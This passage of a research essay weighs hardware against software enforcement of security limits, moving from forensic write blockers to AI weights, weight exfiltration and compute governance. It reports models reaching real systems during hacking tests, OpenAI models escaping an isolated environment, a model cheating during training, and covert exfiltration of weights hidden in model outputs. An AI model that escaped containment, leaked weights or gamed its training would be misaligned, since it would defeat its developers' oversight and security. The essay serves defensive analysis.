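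CRU, which sells WiebeTech blockers, takes a more favorable view of hardware in general. Its *Write Blockers* argues that lights and switches make hardware blockers easy to use and their function clear. A light is useful if it shows an examiner that the device has power and is in the right mode, but it would not help much with either of SEC Consult's problems unless it also showed that writes were getting through or piling up in memory.

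A test of four devices by one company can't establish a failure rate, and the testers were looking for faults, which examiners don't usually do at work. The test does refute the strong version of the practitioners' belief, that an examiner can't make a mistake after attaching a hardware blocker. It doesn't show whether mistakes are rarer with hardware than with software.

### The Therac-25 and the Therac-20

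A medical case comes closer to a direct comparison of software and hardware locks. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with either an electron beam or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). An older model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits that could stop the beam. On the Therac-25, the manufacturer, AECL, relied largely on software for the same protection.

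The best-documented accidents happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. In March 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when the patient needed "e" for electrons. She noticed, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and quickly confirmed the other settings. The screen showed that the beam was ready, and she switched it on.

Her correction had reached only part of the program. One routine set the beam and another moved the machine's turntable. If the operator completed the form and then quickly edited it, the beam routine had already read the old entry and did not read the form again, while the turntable routine used the new entry. The turntable was then in position for electrons, but the beam still had its X-ray settings. The software apparently had no check for this mismatch.

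The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. It also indicated that the patient had received far too little radiation. The operator was used to harmless pauses, so she pressed "P" to proceed, and the machine fired again. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, roughly 90 to 140 times the 180 rads the doctors had prescribed. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after treating the first patient, the same operator treated a second, who died within a month. The hospital's physicist worked with the operator to reproduce the fault, and they found that it depended on how fast she typed.

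The older machine, the Therac-20, had the same bug. Students trained on one at a joint radiation therapy centre in Chicago, where the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped whenever a new class started. This could happen three times a week and then stop for months. After he heard about the accidents, he found that students were triggering the bug by editing the settings in unusual ways. The protective circuits prevented the beam from turning on, so the only result was a blown fuse.

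This is strong evidence that separate hardware can keep a software fault from causing harm, but it does not show that people make fewer mistakes with hardware. If anything, operators seem to have triggered the fault more often in Chicago than in Tyler, probably because the Chicago operators were students. The Tyler hospital had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. The hardware also hid the problem for years, because a blown fuse gave nobody much reason to examine the software.

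After an earlier overdose, AECL modified the machines and told users in a letter that the changes had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed strange burns a few months later, the hospital's staff did not suspect an overdose, partly because of this letter. They might have been even slower to suspect a machine with hardware protection.

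The accidents cannot be used to calculate an error rate either. Feitelson's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, reports 11 machines in the United States and Canada. Dividing six accidents by 11 machines is not very informative without the number of treatments, and there is no matching count for the Therac-20. Leveson's *Medical Devices* also notes that no authority officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete.

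The Tyler operator's role also differs from the one in the practitioners' complaint. She corrected a typing error in the way the machine allowed, and the code failed. She did not switch off a working safeguard or choose a wrong setting for it. Leveson and Turner call the accidents "fairly unique" in involving coding errors. They write that most computer-related accidents come from incomplete requirements, which is closer to how HDL 0.4 missed a newer write command.

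### The key switch in the Triton attack

The Therac-20's circuits worked without anyone having to remember them, but many physical locks depend more on people. In 2017, attackers broke into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East with malicious software known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan. The system used Triconex controllers, made by Schneider Electric, which shut a plant down when conditions become dangerous. Each controller has a physical key switch that blocks changes to its program in the "run" position and allows them in the "program" position.

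Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by an industrial security company, found that the switch was in the program position while the plant was operating. Someone may have forgotten to turn it back, or left it there to avoid another trip to the cabinet. Either way, the lock was working but open, the same kind of failure that practitioners attribute to software blockers. The web summary of the report, Dragos' *TRISIS*, adds that the plant had connected the safety system to its operations network, against best practice.

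Sources differ on how much difference the key would have made. Schneider said, according to SecurityWeek, that the malware would not have worked if the plant had followed the recommended procedures. Schneider had an interest in saying so, because its older controllers also had a vulnerability that the attackers used. But the US government's ICS-CERT agrees, in its advisory *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), that this malware needed the key in the program position. Dragos is more cautious and writes only that the attackers would have faced "a more difficult challenge". Dragos's wording is safer, since determined attackers could have waited for an engineer to turn the key for a legitimate update.

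The switch was also only partly a hardware lock. CyberArk's *Anatomy of the Triton Malware Attack* explains that the controller's firmware uses the key's position to decide whether to accept new software. According to CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), a US government analysis, a compromised controller carried out the attackers' commands "regardless of key switch position". Turning the key back at that point would not have shut them out. Leveson's *The Therac-25*, written thirty years after the accidents, describes a wider trend in which software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use.

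Official advice now assumes that people will make mistakes with the key. ICS-CERT relays Schneider's recommendation that operators' screens show an alarm whenever a switch is in the program position, so that software monitors the physical lock. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) repeats this recommendation and also calls for formal procedures for changing the key's position and regular audits of the keys.

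Triton is a single incident, so it shows that people do leave physical locks open, but not how often. It came to light partly by luck. According to the FBI, bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant shut down safely, which led to the investigation. A key left in the wrong position at a plant that nobody attacks would probably never appear in a public report.

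## Why separate hardware helps, and whether the reasons apply to weights and compute

Engineers worked out most of the case for a separate device in the early 1970s, and it does not depend on error counts. They were trying to solve a different problem. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and feared that one of them would write a program to take control of the machine.

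### The reference monitor

Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, handle every request, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

Anderson's example of a failure was the HIS 635, a Honeywell computer. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read a file or print, a program had to call the operating system, which turned off this memory check while it did the work. The operating system could not be relied on to enforce the limits itself, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify completely, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

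A hardware write blocker comes much closer to meeting Anderson's requirements than a DOS software blocker, which is small enough to check but is not tamper-proof and cannot intercept every request. Even the hardware blocker misses the garbage collection in solid-state drives. Coastal Carolina University's *forensic hardware*, a course page, also warns that some drives store commands they have already received and may carry them out when the power returns. A blocker attached in the meantime would not intercept those commands.

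*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains why protection mechanisms should be small. Ordinary users don't try forbidden things, so normal use doesn't reveal a mistake that opens an unwanted path. Someone has to find it by reading the program line by line or examining the circuit, which is practical only if the design is simple.

They also argue for safe defaults, meaning that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can never use and staff can use only in an emergency. An allow-list, like the one the Canadian police adopted for HDL, is a safe default.

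### Separate, single-purpose and on by default

Hardware blockers run software too. CRU describes its products as write-blocking software on a controller chip inside a portable device. In the thread *Software Write Blocker Box* on the practitioners' forum Forensic Focus, a user named jaclaz calls such products "dedicated hardware and dedicated software", citing their upgradeable firmware as proof. The advantage of hardware blockers might therefore come from being separate devices, from doing only one job, or from working without anyone having to start them.

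Two devices show the difference. The sliding lock on the side of an SD memory card is hardware, but the software that enforces it runs on the computer the lock is supposed to restrict. According to the SD Card Association's *Physical Layer Simplified Specification Version 3.01* (2010), the card's own circuitry does not detect the switch's position, and the computer is responsible for blocking writes when the switch is locked. A program that ignores the switch can write to the card.

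The FIREBrick is nearly the reverse. *Open Forensic Devices* (Tobin and Gladyshev, 2015) describes this write blocker, built from an ordinary PC motherboard, memory and a power supply for about €100. It runs a stripped-down version of Linux, which the builder can store in the motherboard's BIOS chip so that the machine never starts from the evidence disk. The examiner's laptop connects to it over a network cable, and the disk appears there as read-only. The box contains no special hardware, but a program on the laptop still has no direct route to the disk.

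This suggests, but does not prove, that separation provides most of the protection against programs that bypass a blocker. Tobin and Gladyshev report copying speeds but no tests of which commands get through. The FIREBrick also falls short of Anderson's requirement that the checkpoint be small, because even a minimal Linux system with a network service and a web interface almost certainly has more code than the operating system he thought too big to check.

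It also helps for a device to have a single purpose, because every added function is one more thing to attack and to review. Meffert, Baggili and Breitinger (2016), in *Deleting collected digital evidence by exploiting a widely adopted hardware write blocker*, attacked a device that had gained network features. Its write blocking was sound, but they could corrupt the copies it made.

For careless users, the default setting probably matters most. OpenText's *Tableau Forensic FireWire Bridge T9*, a hardware blocker, has a light that shows whether writing is blocked. The switch that allows writing is inside the device, so an examiner is unlikely to flip it by accident. But a laboratory can also set a software blocker to start with the computer, and Lyle and Black tested tools set up this way. Much of the protection against forgetfulness may therefore be available without buying hardware.

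### Careless users and hostile ones

Anderson wrote that designers of commercial computers had assumed a benign environment, so their controls were meant only to "contain accidents or errors". Saltzer and Schroeder class systems with only such controls as unprotected, even when the controls prevent enough mistakes that any breach is probably deliberate.

Most write blocking is mistake prevention in this sense, since the examiner wants the disk to stay unchanged. But CGSecurity's *Forensics*, part of the manual for a data-recovery program, mentions that malware on the examiner's computer may try to infect the disk, and that write protection helps answer a later accusation of tampering. A separate device defends well against such malware, which can send commands over the cable but cannot reprogram a well-designed blocker.

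Separate hardware is a much weaker defence against someone who can physically tamper with it. Anderson stated that the reference monitor assumes adequate physical security. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds that this assumption is a problem for AI chips. Many chips already have security features that could help enforce export rules, but manufacturers do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the chip in hand. CNAS adds that the attacker could be a company trying to evade regulations, not only an enemy state.

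How hostile the owner is makes a large difference. A company or state that has accepted a limit may want to cheat without anyone finding out. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell to such covert cheats. Cheating does not pay if

probability of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain.

Suppose the penalty a company faces if caught is 20 times what it could gain. Inspectors who detect one attempt in ten would be enough to deter it, because the expected penalty (0.1 × 20) is twice the gain. If the penalty were only five times the gain, the expected penalty would be half the gain, and the same inspectors would not deter it. Under this rule, a chip can be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves marks, rather than tamper-proof, as long as someone looks for the marks and the penalty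 is real. Tamper evidence will not deter an owner who no longer cares about getting caught.

### Four tasks compared

The table compares protecting a disk with the three AI restrictions. "Device" in the last row means whatever enforces the limit.

| | Protecting a disk | Preventing changes to weights | Preventing export of weights | Limiting compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the forbidden act show in a single command? | Yes, a command that modifies the disk | Yes, a write to the stored file | No, only in where the data goes and how much | No, only in a total, often across many chips |
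| Does legitimate work need the same act? | No | Training does, running a finished model does not | Yes, running a model requires reading its weights | Yes, all AI work uses compute |
| Can a hash reveal a failure afterwards? | Usually | Yes, if the attacker cannot alter the reference hash | No, the original stays the same | No |
| Is the user careless or hostile? | Mostly careless | Either | Often hostile, sometimes careless | Careless about a company's own quota, possibly hostile to a government's limit |
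| Who holds the device? | An investigator who wants it to work | The developer or its cloud provider | The developer or its cloud provider | Usually the company under the limit |

Preventing changes to finished weights is the closest match to protecting a disk. Once a developer has approved a model, the servers that run it only need to read its weights file, so a device that blocked every write would not interfere with them. If the file did change, a hash check would detect the change and the developer could restore a clean copy, although customers might have used the altered model in the meantime.

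The match is not exact. A device on the storage cable would not detect changes to the copy of the weights that produces the answers, because that copy is in the server's working memory. A hash only proves that a file is the approved version, so it would not expose a change secretly made during training, before approval. Saltzer and Schroeder also warn that a clever attacker can undo records of tampering kept inside the system, which is a good reason to store the reference hash outside it.

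Training constantly writes new weights, so any lock on the weights must open for authorised work. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend locks that need two keys, held by different people, so that no single accident or breach of trust is enough to open them. They also mention a file that changes only if two users agree. The controllers in the Triton attack had a single key switch, which one person could leave unlocked. A two-person rule would suit approved weights better than a training run, because approved weights rarely change, while a training run would have to stop and wait for approval.

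### Reading, copying and export

A write blocker lets people copy a disk without altering it. *A Strategy for Testing Hardware Write Block Devices*, by NIST staff, requires a blocker to return whatever data a read command requests. If a developer put such a device on the storage that holds its weights, it would protect the weights from alteration but still let a thief copy them perfectly. Saltzer and Schroeder treat unauthorised modification and unauthorised release as separate kinds of violation, and write blockers prevent only modification.

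A developer cannot block all reads of the weights, because a server has to load them before it can run the model. A server and a thief use the same read commands, and differ only in where they send the data next. Controls on export therefore have to monitor data leaving the network.

An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave in a given time, is one such control. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic uses egress limits, and it recommends restricting and monitoring every outbound channel. It also suggests letting a message leave a server only if it answers an incoming request. The size of the weights helps the defender, because a thief who could sneak out one gigabyte a day would need 200 days to steal a 200-gigabyte model.

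But customers must still receive answers, and a thief who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in them. Language models choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and a thief can use that freedom to encode a message. An operator can defend against this by checking whether the model would have produced those answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a test that an operator can apply after every response while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. Across four models, the test quickly caught every simulated leak that ignored the random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. Within 250 responses, it did not detect some leaks that took the seed into account and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token.

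At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a whole 200-gigabyte model would take about 53 trillion tokens, and the thief would have to collect them all. A 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers. If the thief already had an encrypted copy of the weights, the key might be all they needed.

Outsiders may be able to approximate a model without access to the server that stores it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that someone who queries a model over time can recover approximate weights or details of its design. A rival can also train a new model on the answers, though the original model's refusals might keep the new one from learning the most dangerous abilities. Access restrictions on the stored weights can't prevent either, whether they are enforced in software or hardware.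 Google DeepMind proposes narrow interfaces, along with detection and rate limits if the threat proves real.

Export is also permanent. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss keeping a reliable record of theft instead of preventing it. Their example is a military plan, which an army can replace if it knows the enemy has it. A developer cannot make a stolen model worthless by replacing it, because the copy works just as well after the theft is discovered. Saltzer and Schroeder also found that computer systems that kept some control over information after releasing it were rare and incomplete.

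### Counting compute

A write blocker can check each command as it arrives, but a compute limit requires a running total, because a prohibited training run uses the same multiplications and additions as a permitted one. The total has to cover every chip, or the owner can avoid the limit by spreading the work around. If 100,000 chips share a run of 10^26 operations equally, each performs only 10^21. The purpose of a computation is even harder to check. The US rule on remote access exempts recommender systems, but a circuit that counts arithmetic operations cannot easily distinguish a recommender from a chatbot.

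Export controls avoid the counting problem by capping the performance of chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) points out that such a cap is no use for customers who are supposed to run the most advanced models. It proposes chips that run at full speed and slow down only when necessary. It also observes that most existing ideas for hardware enforcement are policy proposals that engineers could not yet build.

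Safe defaults are also more disruptive for AI chips than for write blockers. An examiner whose blocker wrongly refuses a read loses a few minutes. If chips stop because a licence has not arrived, a training run on thousands of them may stop too. Saltzer and Schroeder count denying authorised users access as itself a security violation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that chips prove their compliance at regular intervals, but acknowledges that some are not always connected to a network. Owners would reasonably ask for grace periods, which cheats could exploit.

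Who sets the rules matters as much as how the circuit is designed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a separate processor that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the processor's rules. If the owner sets them, the processor resembles a write blocker, because the person who holds it wants it to work, whereas rules set by states would restrain that person.

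Each side would also have to trust a circuit it may not have made. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) write in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that the integrity of advanced chips is hard to verify and that no single technique protects them sufficiently. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) calls for designs that are fully open source and auditable. Everyone could then review the designs, but someone would still have to show that the finished chip matches them. Separate hardware may therefore do worse than a short program on Anderson's third requirement, that people can check the whole mechanism.

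### Three positions

Hardware's advantage may carry over to AI and may be even greater there. AI developers have more settings than a forensic laboratory, more people who can change them, and more pressure to change them quickly. The software that manages their servers is far larger than the operating system Anderson rejected, and a single failure to stop export of the weights can't be undone. An AI model that runs code on a developer's machines can also search for a way past a software control, but it can't open the computer's case. That is a good reason to put limits "below the model's reach", as *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* recommends.

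Some supporters extend the argument to companies and states that own the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes tamper-proof caps on arithmetic operations, either in the chip itself or in an added module. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that there be no technically viable way to get around the check, even with sophisticated physical tampering. Their best answer to the problem of ownership is the number of chips an owner would have to attack. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes modifying or probing thousands of chips one at a time as economically implausible, even for highly capable actors. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of varied security blocks through each chip to make it harder to attack.

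If this view is right, most failures of software limits at AI developers will involve wrong settings, or programs that reached a control running on the same machine as them, and a separate device would have stopped these failures. Attacks on hardware will also be expensive and hard to repeat across many chips, even for the chips' owner.

The opposite position is that the comparison fails because the restricted party owns the hardware. Almost all forensic experience with write blockers comes from people who wanted them to work. A chip's owner can experiment on it in private for months, and a method or key found that way might work on every chip of the same model. Saltzer and Schroeder give a reason to distrust estimates of the resources an attack would require. Attackers often succeed by finding a mistake in the implementation, and nobody can reliably predict how long that will take. *Hardware-Enabled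 Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still lists protection against well-resourced tampering, possibly by states, as an open challenge. Hardware flaws are also slow to fix, because new chips take years to design and even longer to replace old ones.

This objection is strongest for government limits on compute. A developer that guards its own weights holds the device and wants it to work, so the objection applies only to insiders with physical access, or to a cloud provider the developer does not trust. If the objection is right, researchers with a commercial chip in hand should be able to defeat its protection at modest cost, hardware should fail through tampering more often than through wrong settings, and a chip that is reliable in a guarded building should be unreliable in its owner's. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the working-paper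 version of the LessWrong post, accepts part of the objection. It makes guards, access controls and inspections a prerequisite, and does not rely on seals or secret keys in chips as the only layer of defence.

Another possibility is that hardware helps against error but not against evasion. Without breaking the device, someone determined to get round a limit can query the model, use older chips that lack the new controls, rent computing power elsewhere, or wait for an authorised update. Hardware could still make evasion more expensive and easier to trace, but stopping it would also require inspectors and penalties.

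In that case, accidental failures should become rare once a company installs separate hardware, and most of the remaining failures should be deliberate. Evaders will probably bypass the device more often than they defeat it. Tamper-evident chips should deter companies that expect an inspection, but not a state that has openly abandoned the agreement.

Accidents alone cannot show which of the three positions is right, because all three are compatible with a separate device helping a careless person who wants the lock to work. Deliberate attacks are more informative, especially how much they cost, whether they required physical access, and whether the attacker could repeat them on a thousand more chips.

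## Incidents in which software restrictions at AI developers failed

AI developers seldom publish details of their security failures, but since 2023 companies and outside investigators have described several clearly enough to show which restriction should have applied and why it failed. More of these cases involve careless people than hostile ones, and the earliest closely resembles an examiner's mistake with a disk.

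### A download link that allowed writing

In July 2020, Microsoft AI researchers published a link on GitHub, a code-sharing website, so that visitors could download image-recognition models. Wiz, the cloud security company that found the problem, reported in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the link gave full control over the files instead of read-only access. Anyone with the link could replace or delete the models.

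The link contained a Shared Access Signature (SAS) token, a signed string of text that Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, accepts in place of a login. Whoever creates a token decides which files it covers, what its holder may do with them and when it expires. This token covered the whole storage account, which also held 38 terabytes of private data. It was set to expire on 5 October 2021, but on 6 October someone extended it to 2051.

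The private data included backups of two former employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The risk to the models was arguably worse, because their file format can run code when a user opens the file. An attacker could have hidden malicious code in every model and infected the computers of people who downloaded them. Neither Wiz nor Microsoft reports that anyone did this. Wiz alerted Microsoft on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled the token two days later.

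Microsoft (2023) wrote that neither Azure's storage nor the token feature had a security flaw. If so, the failure fits practitioners' complaint about software write blockers, that the tool works but someone sets it wrongly. Wiz also blames the design. The user's browser creates this type of token, so Azure keeps no record of it and administrators cannot look up which tokens exist. The storage account still appeared completely private to anyone who checked its settings. Wiz has a good point, because a visible mistake would probably not have lasted almost three years.

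Microsoft also had a scanner that searched public code for exposed credentials. It had found this link, but the finding was marked as a false positive. Microsoft does not say whether a person or a program dismissed it.

A write blocker in front of the storage would have stopped outsiders from changing the models but not from reading the private files. The researchers would also have had to disable it whenever they uploaded a new model, and they might well have left it disabled, given that they had renewed the link for another 30 years. Wiz recommends keeping public files in a separate storage account. This requires no special hardware and would have kept the backups out of reach however badly someone configured the token.

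### Three changes to Grok's instructions

In 2025, xAI lost control of the system prompt for its chatbot Grok three times. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Changing it does not alter the model weights but, like tampering with the weights, affects every user at once.

In February, users discovered an instruction in the prompt of xAI's chatbot to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change, believing it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). Evidently one person could change the prompt alone. Users were able to point out the change because xAI let them read the prompt, and the company then reversed it.

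On 14 May, someone made another unauthorised change, and Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. This time xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. In its statement, which VentureBeat reprints, the company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not skip the review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not say who had made the change or how.

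The third failure, less than two months later, had a different cause. On 7 July, an update to other code that Grok relied on brought back old instructions, which changed how the chatbot interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). It was xAI's own update, so nobody had to evade a review. Nvidia made a similar mistake when it accidentally released a driver without its limit on cryptocurrency mining.

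A device that required two people's keys to release a new prompt would have stopped the February change. It would probably have stopped the May change too, if prompts could not reach the chatbot another way. But xAI could get most of this benefit from review software that employees cannot skip, which it promised. Neither the device nor the software would have helped in July, because the people holding the keys would presumably have approved the update.

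### Sabotage of a training project at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* reports that the company said in October that the intern had worked on its advertising technology team, and that the interference had not affected its commercial projects or its large language models. The company also said that social media posts had exaggerated the incident by claiming that the intern disrupted training on more than 8,000 chips and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars.

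The company nevertheless sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleges that he tampered with the project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. Insurance Journal (2024) describes the target as infrastructure for training large language models, which is hard to reconcile with the October statement unless the attack did no lasting damage. All of this is the company's account, and a search found no report of a ruling.

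It is unclear which permissions the intern had, so perhaps no restriction failed and the company trusted him with the code. In either case, a device that blocked writes would have been little use, because people working on a training project have to edit its code.

Hardware could at least protect earlier copies of the weights, so that a company could return to a good one after sabotage. Anthropic returned to an earlier copy for a different reason in February 2026, because its model had begun to cheat on tasks. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from a copy saved before the model learned to cheat (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

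### The leak of LLaMA

In February 2023, Meta announced its language model LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers. Meta approved applicants case by case and licensed the model only for noncommercial use. Within days, the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file to each other, so Meta had no central server to shut down. CyberScoop reports that a download link appeared on the message board 4chan and quickly spread.

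Meta sent takedown requests, and at least one copy on GitHub went offline, but by then the weights could no longer be recalled. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* calls the incident the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

Meta said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", so the leaker may have been an approved researcher or someone who got the file by deception. The approval process controlled only who received a copy from Meta. After that, the company relied on recipients to follow its licence. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called the protections "seemingly minimal" in a US Senate letter (2023) to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread and asked which technical safeguards it had used.

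The leak is therefore weak evidence against software enforcement, because by then software was enforcing almost no restrictions on the weights. A separate device at Meta would not have prevented the leak either, since the company meant to share the weights with researchers. The senators asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model online or in a restricted environment run by Meta. Either option would have kept the weights at Meta but ruled out some research that requires a full copy.

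### Anthropic's test environments

In the newest case, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic had asked the models to break into simulated computers and told them they had no internet access. An outside company called Irregular provided the machines for some of these tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had left those machines online, after a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious incident, the models reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

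The earliest incidents date from April 2026, but neither company knew about the open connection until late July. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything either. Anthropic went looking only because OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's case shows that AI systems can also get past a restriction that is switched on.

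According to Anthropic, staff could have found the problem sooner by testing every route to the internet before the evaluations, watching the logs during them, or reading the records more carefully afterwards. A month later, Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to block all connections except the one to the model and to verify this before every evaluation.

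The test machines have to exchange messages with a model that runs elsewhere, so nobody can disconnect them from the network entirely. A separate firewall, a device that filters network traffic, could let only those messages through, and it would have prevented the incidents if set up correctly. But a tester who wrongly believed that internet access was allowed would have made the same mistake in the firewall's rules. Hardware would have helped most if it had blocked all traffic by default, and software can do that too. Anthropic says it has set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic unless a rule allows it.

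### Accidental changes to model weights

The incident closest to an unintended change to weights also happened at Anthropic. The company tries not to train its models on their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because doing so might teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of training runs to train on the chain of thought anyway.

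The effect is hard to measure, and nobody knows whether those models became better at hiding their reasoning. Neither a hash check nor a write blocker could have helped, because wanted and unwanted changes to the weights reach storage as the same kind of write and differ only in the text that produced them.

Anthropic dealt with the problem through procedure and software. In April 2026, it stopped all changes to its main training environments (the tasks and scoring programs that a model practises on) for about a month while it rebuilt the system. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for misconfiguration, broken tasks or opportunities to cheat, and let them back in only after repairs. The company acknowledges that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, as also happened with Microsoft's link. A separate hardware device would not prevent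 this, because people could ignore its alarms too.

### The cases sorted by cause

The table gives the most likely cause of each failure. In the last column, "device" means separate hardware that enforces the restriction.

| Case | Cause | Would a device have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's download link, 2020–2023 | Mistake | Overwriting yes, reading no |
| Grok, February 2025 | Insider, apparently well-meaning | Yes, if it required a second person's approval |
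| Grok, May 2025 | Probably an insider | Probably, on the same condition |
| Grok, July 2025 | Mistake | No |
| ByteDance's training project, 2024 | Insider, hostile by the company's account | No |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Approved recipient, or someone posing as one | No |
| Anthropic's test environments, 2026 | Mistake, which the models then took advantage of | Yes, with the right rules |
| Anthropic's training runs, 2026 | Mistake | No |
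| OpenAI's test environment, 2026 | AI system | Possibly, if all traffic had to pass through it |

Mistakes are the most common cause of these incidents, which fits the practitioners' view of how software restrictions fail. The incidents give mixed support to their other claim, that hardware would do better. A hardware device would have helped where the forbidden act was never needed in normal work, such as a stranger overwriting a published model or a test machine contacting the internet. It would have made no difference where the harm came from an ordinary act, such as training a model, installing an approved update or giving a researcher a copy.

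No outsider broke in to steal or alter weights in any of these cases. The outsiders who got into Microsoft's storage were Wiz's researchers, who reported what they found. None of the cases involves a limit on compute, although a quarrel over resources may have led to the sabotage at ByteDance.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

These nine failures at six companies are a biased sample, because the public learned of most of them through someone outside the company noticing. Grok's users saw its strange answers within hours, and anyone could download LLaMA. A thief who copies weights has good reason to keep silent, and the developer might never discover the theft or might choose not to disclose it. California's SB 53 will not do much to correct this bias, because its category for stolen weights covers only cases with deaths or injuries.

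The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how thoroughly it searches. A company that never searched would have none to disclose, and would look safer than one that searched and found some. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, Infosecurity Magazine reports, and then extended the search to 481 million records without finding any more.

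The list of incidents leaves out the cases in which software restrictions worked. File permissions at these companies may block thousands of improper requests every day, but nobody publishes the number. There is also no matching collection of cases in which developers relied on separate hardware, so the list cannot show that software fails more often than hardware does.

### How often misconfiguration causes breaches

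Larger samples exist for data breaches in general, but not for breaches at AI developers. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) attributes 8% of breaches to "miscellaneous errors", down from 12% in the 2025 edition and 25% in 2024. The 2026 sample includes over 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). The sample covers the year to the end of October 2025.

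Misconfiguration is only part of that 8%. Becker's Hospital Review, which summarises the results for healthcare, also lists data sent to the wrong person and lost devices among the common errors. The figure covers all breaches, not just those involving cloud services. Computer Weekly notes that the data are weighted towards North America. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, errors caused 14% of breaches, down from 19% a year earlier.

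Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) gives newer figures for cloud services. In the second half of 2025, attackers first got in through misconfiguration in 21% of the incidents in Google's own cloud, down from 29.4% in the first half. Flaws in other companies' software accounted for 44.5%, and weak or missing passwords and other credentials for 27.2%. Google warns that the data are a subset of what it observed and may not represent all its customers.

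The same report also gives figures from Google's security firm Mandiant, which investigates breaches at companies that use various cloud providers. Attackers got in through misconfiguration in only 7% of Mandiant's cases in the same six months, and through software flaws in 2%. The gap between 44.5% and 2% for software flaws in the two sets suggests that these percentages depend heavily on whose incidents an investigator sees, and a developer could not use either set to predict its own risk.

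Google suggests that misconfiguration is declining because safer defaults and automatic checks make such errors harder to exploit. That would be encouraging for software enforcement, but Google sells products with these safeguards, and a smaller share of incidents doesn't necessarily mean fewer incidents. If the total had grown by 40%, misconfiguration's share would have dropped from 29.4% to 21% without any fall in the number of cases. Growth of that size is possible, since attacks through software flaws rose from 2.9% to 44.5% of incidents.

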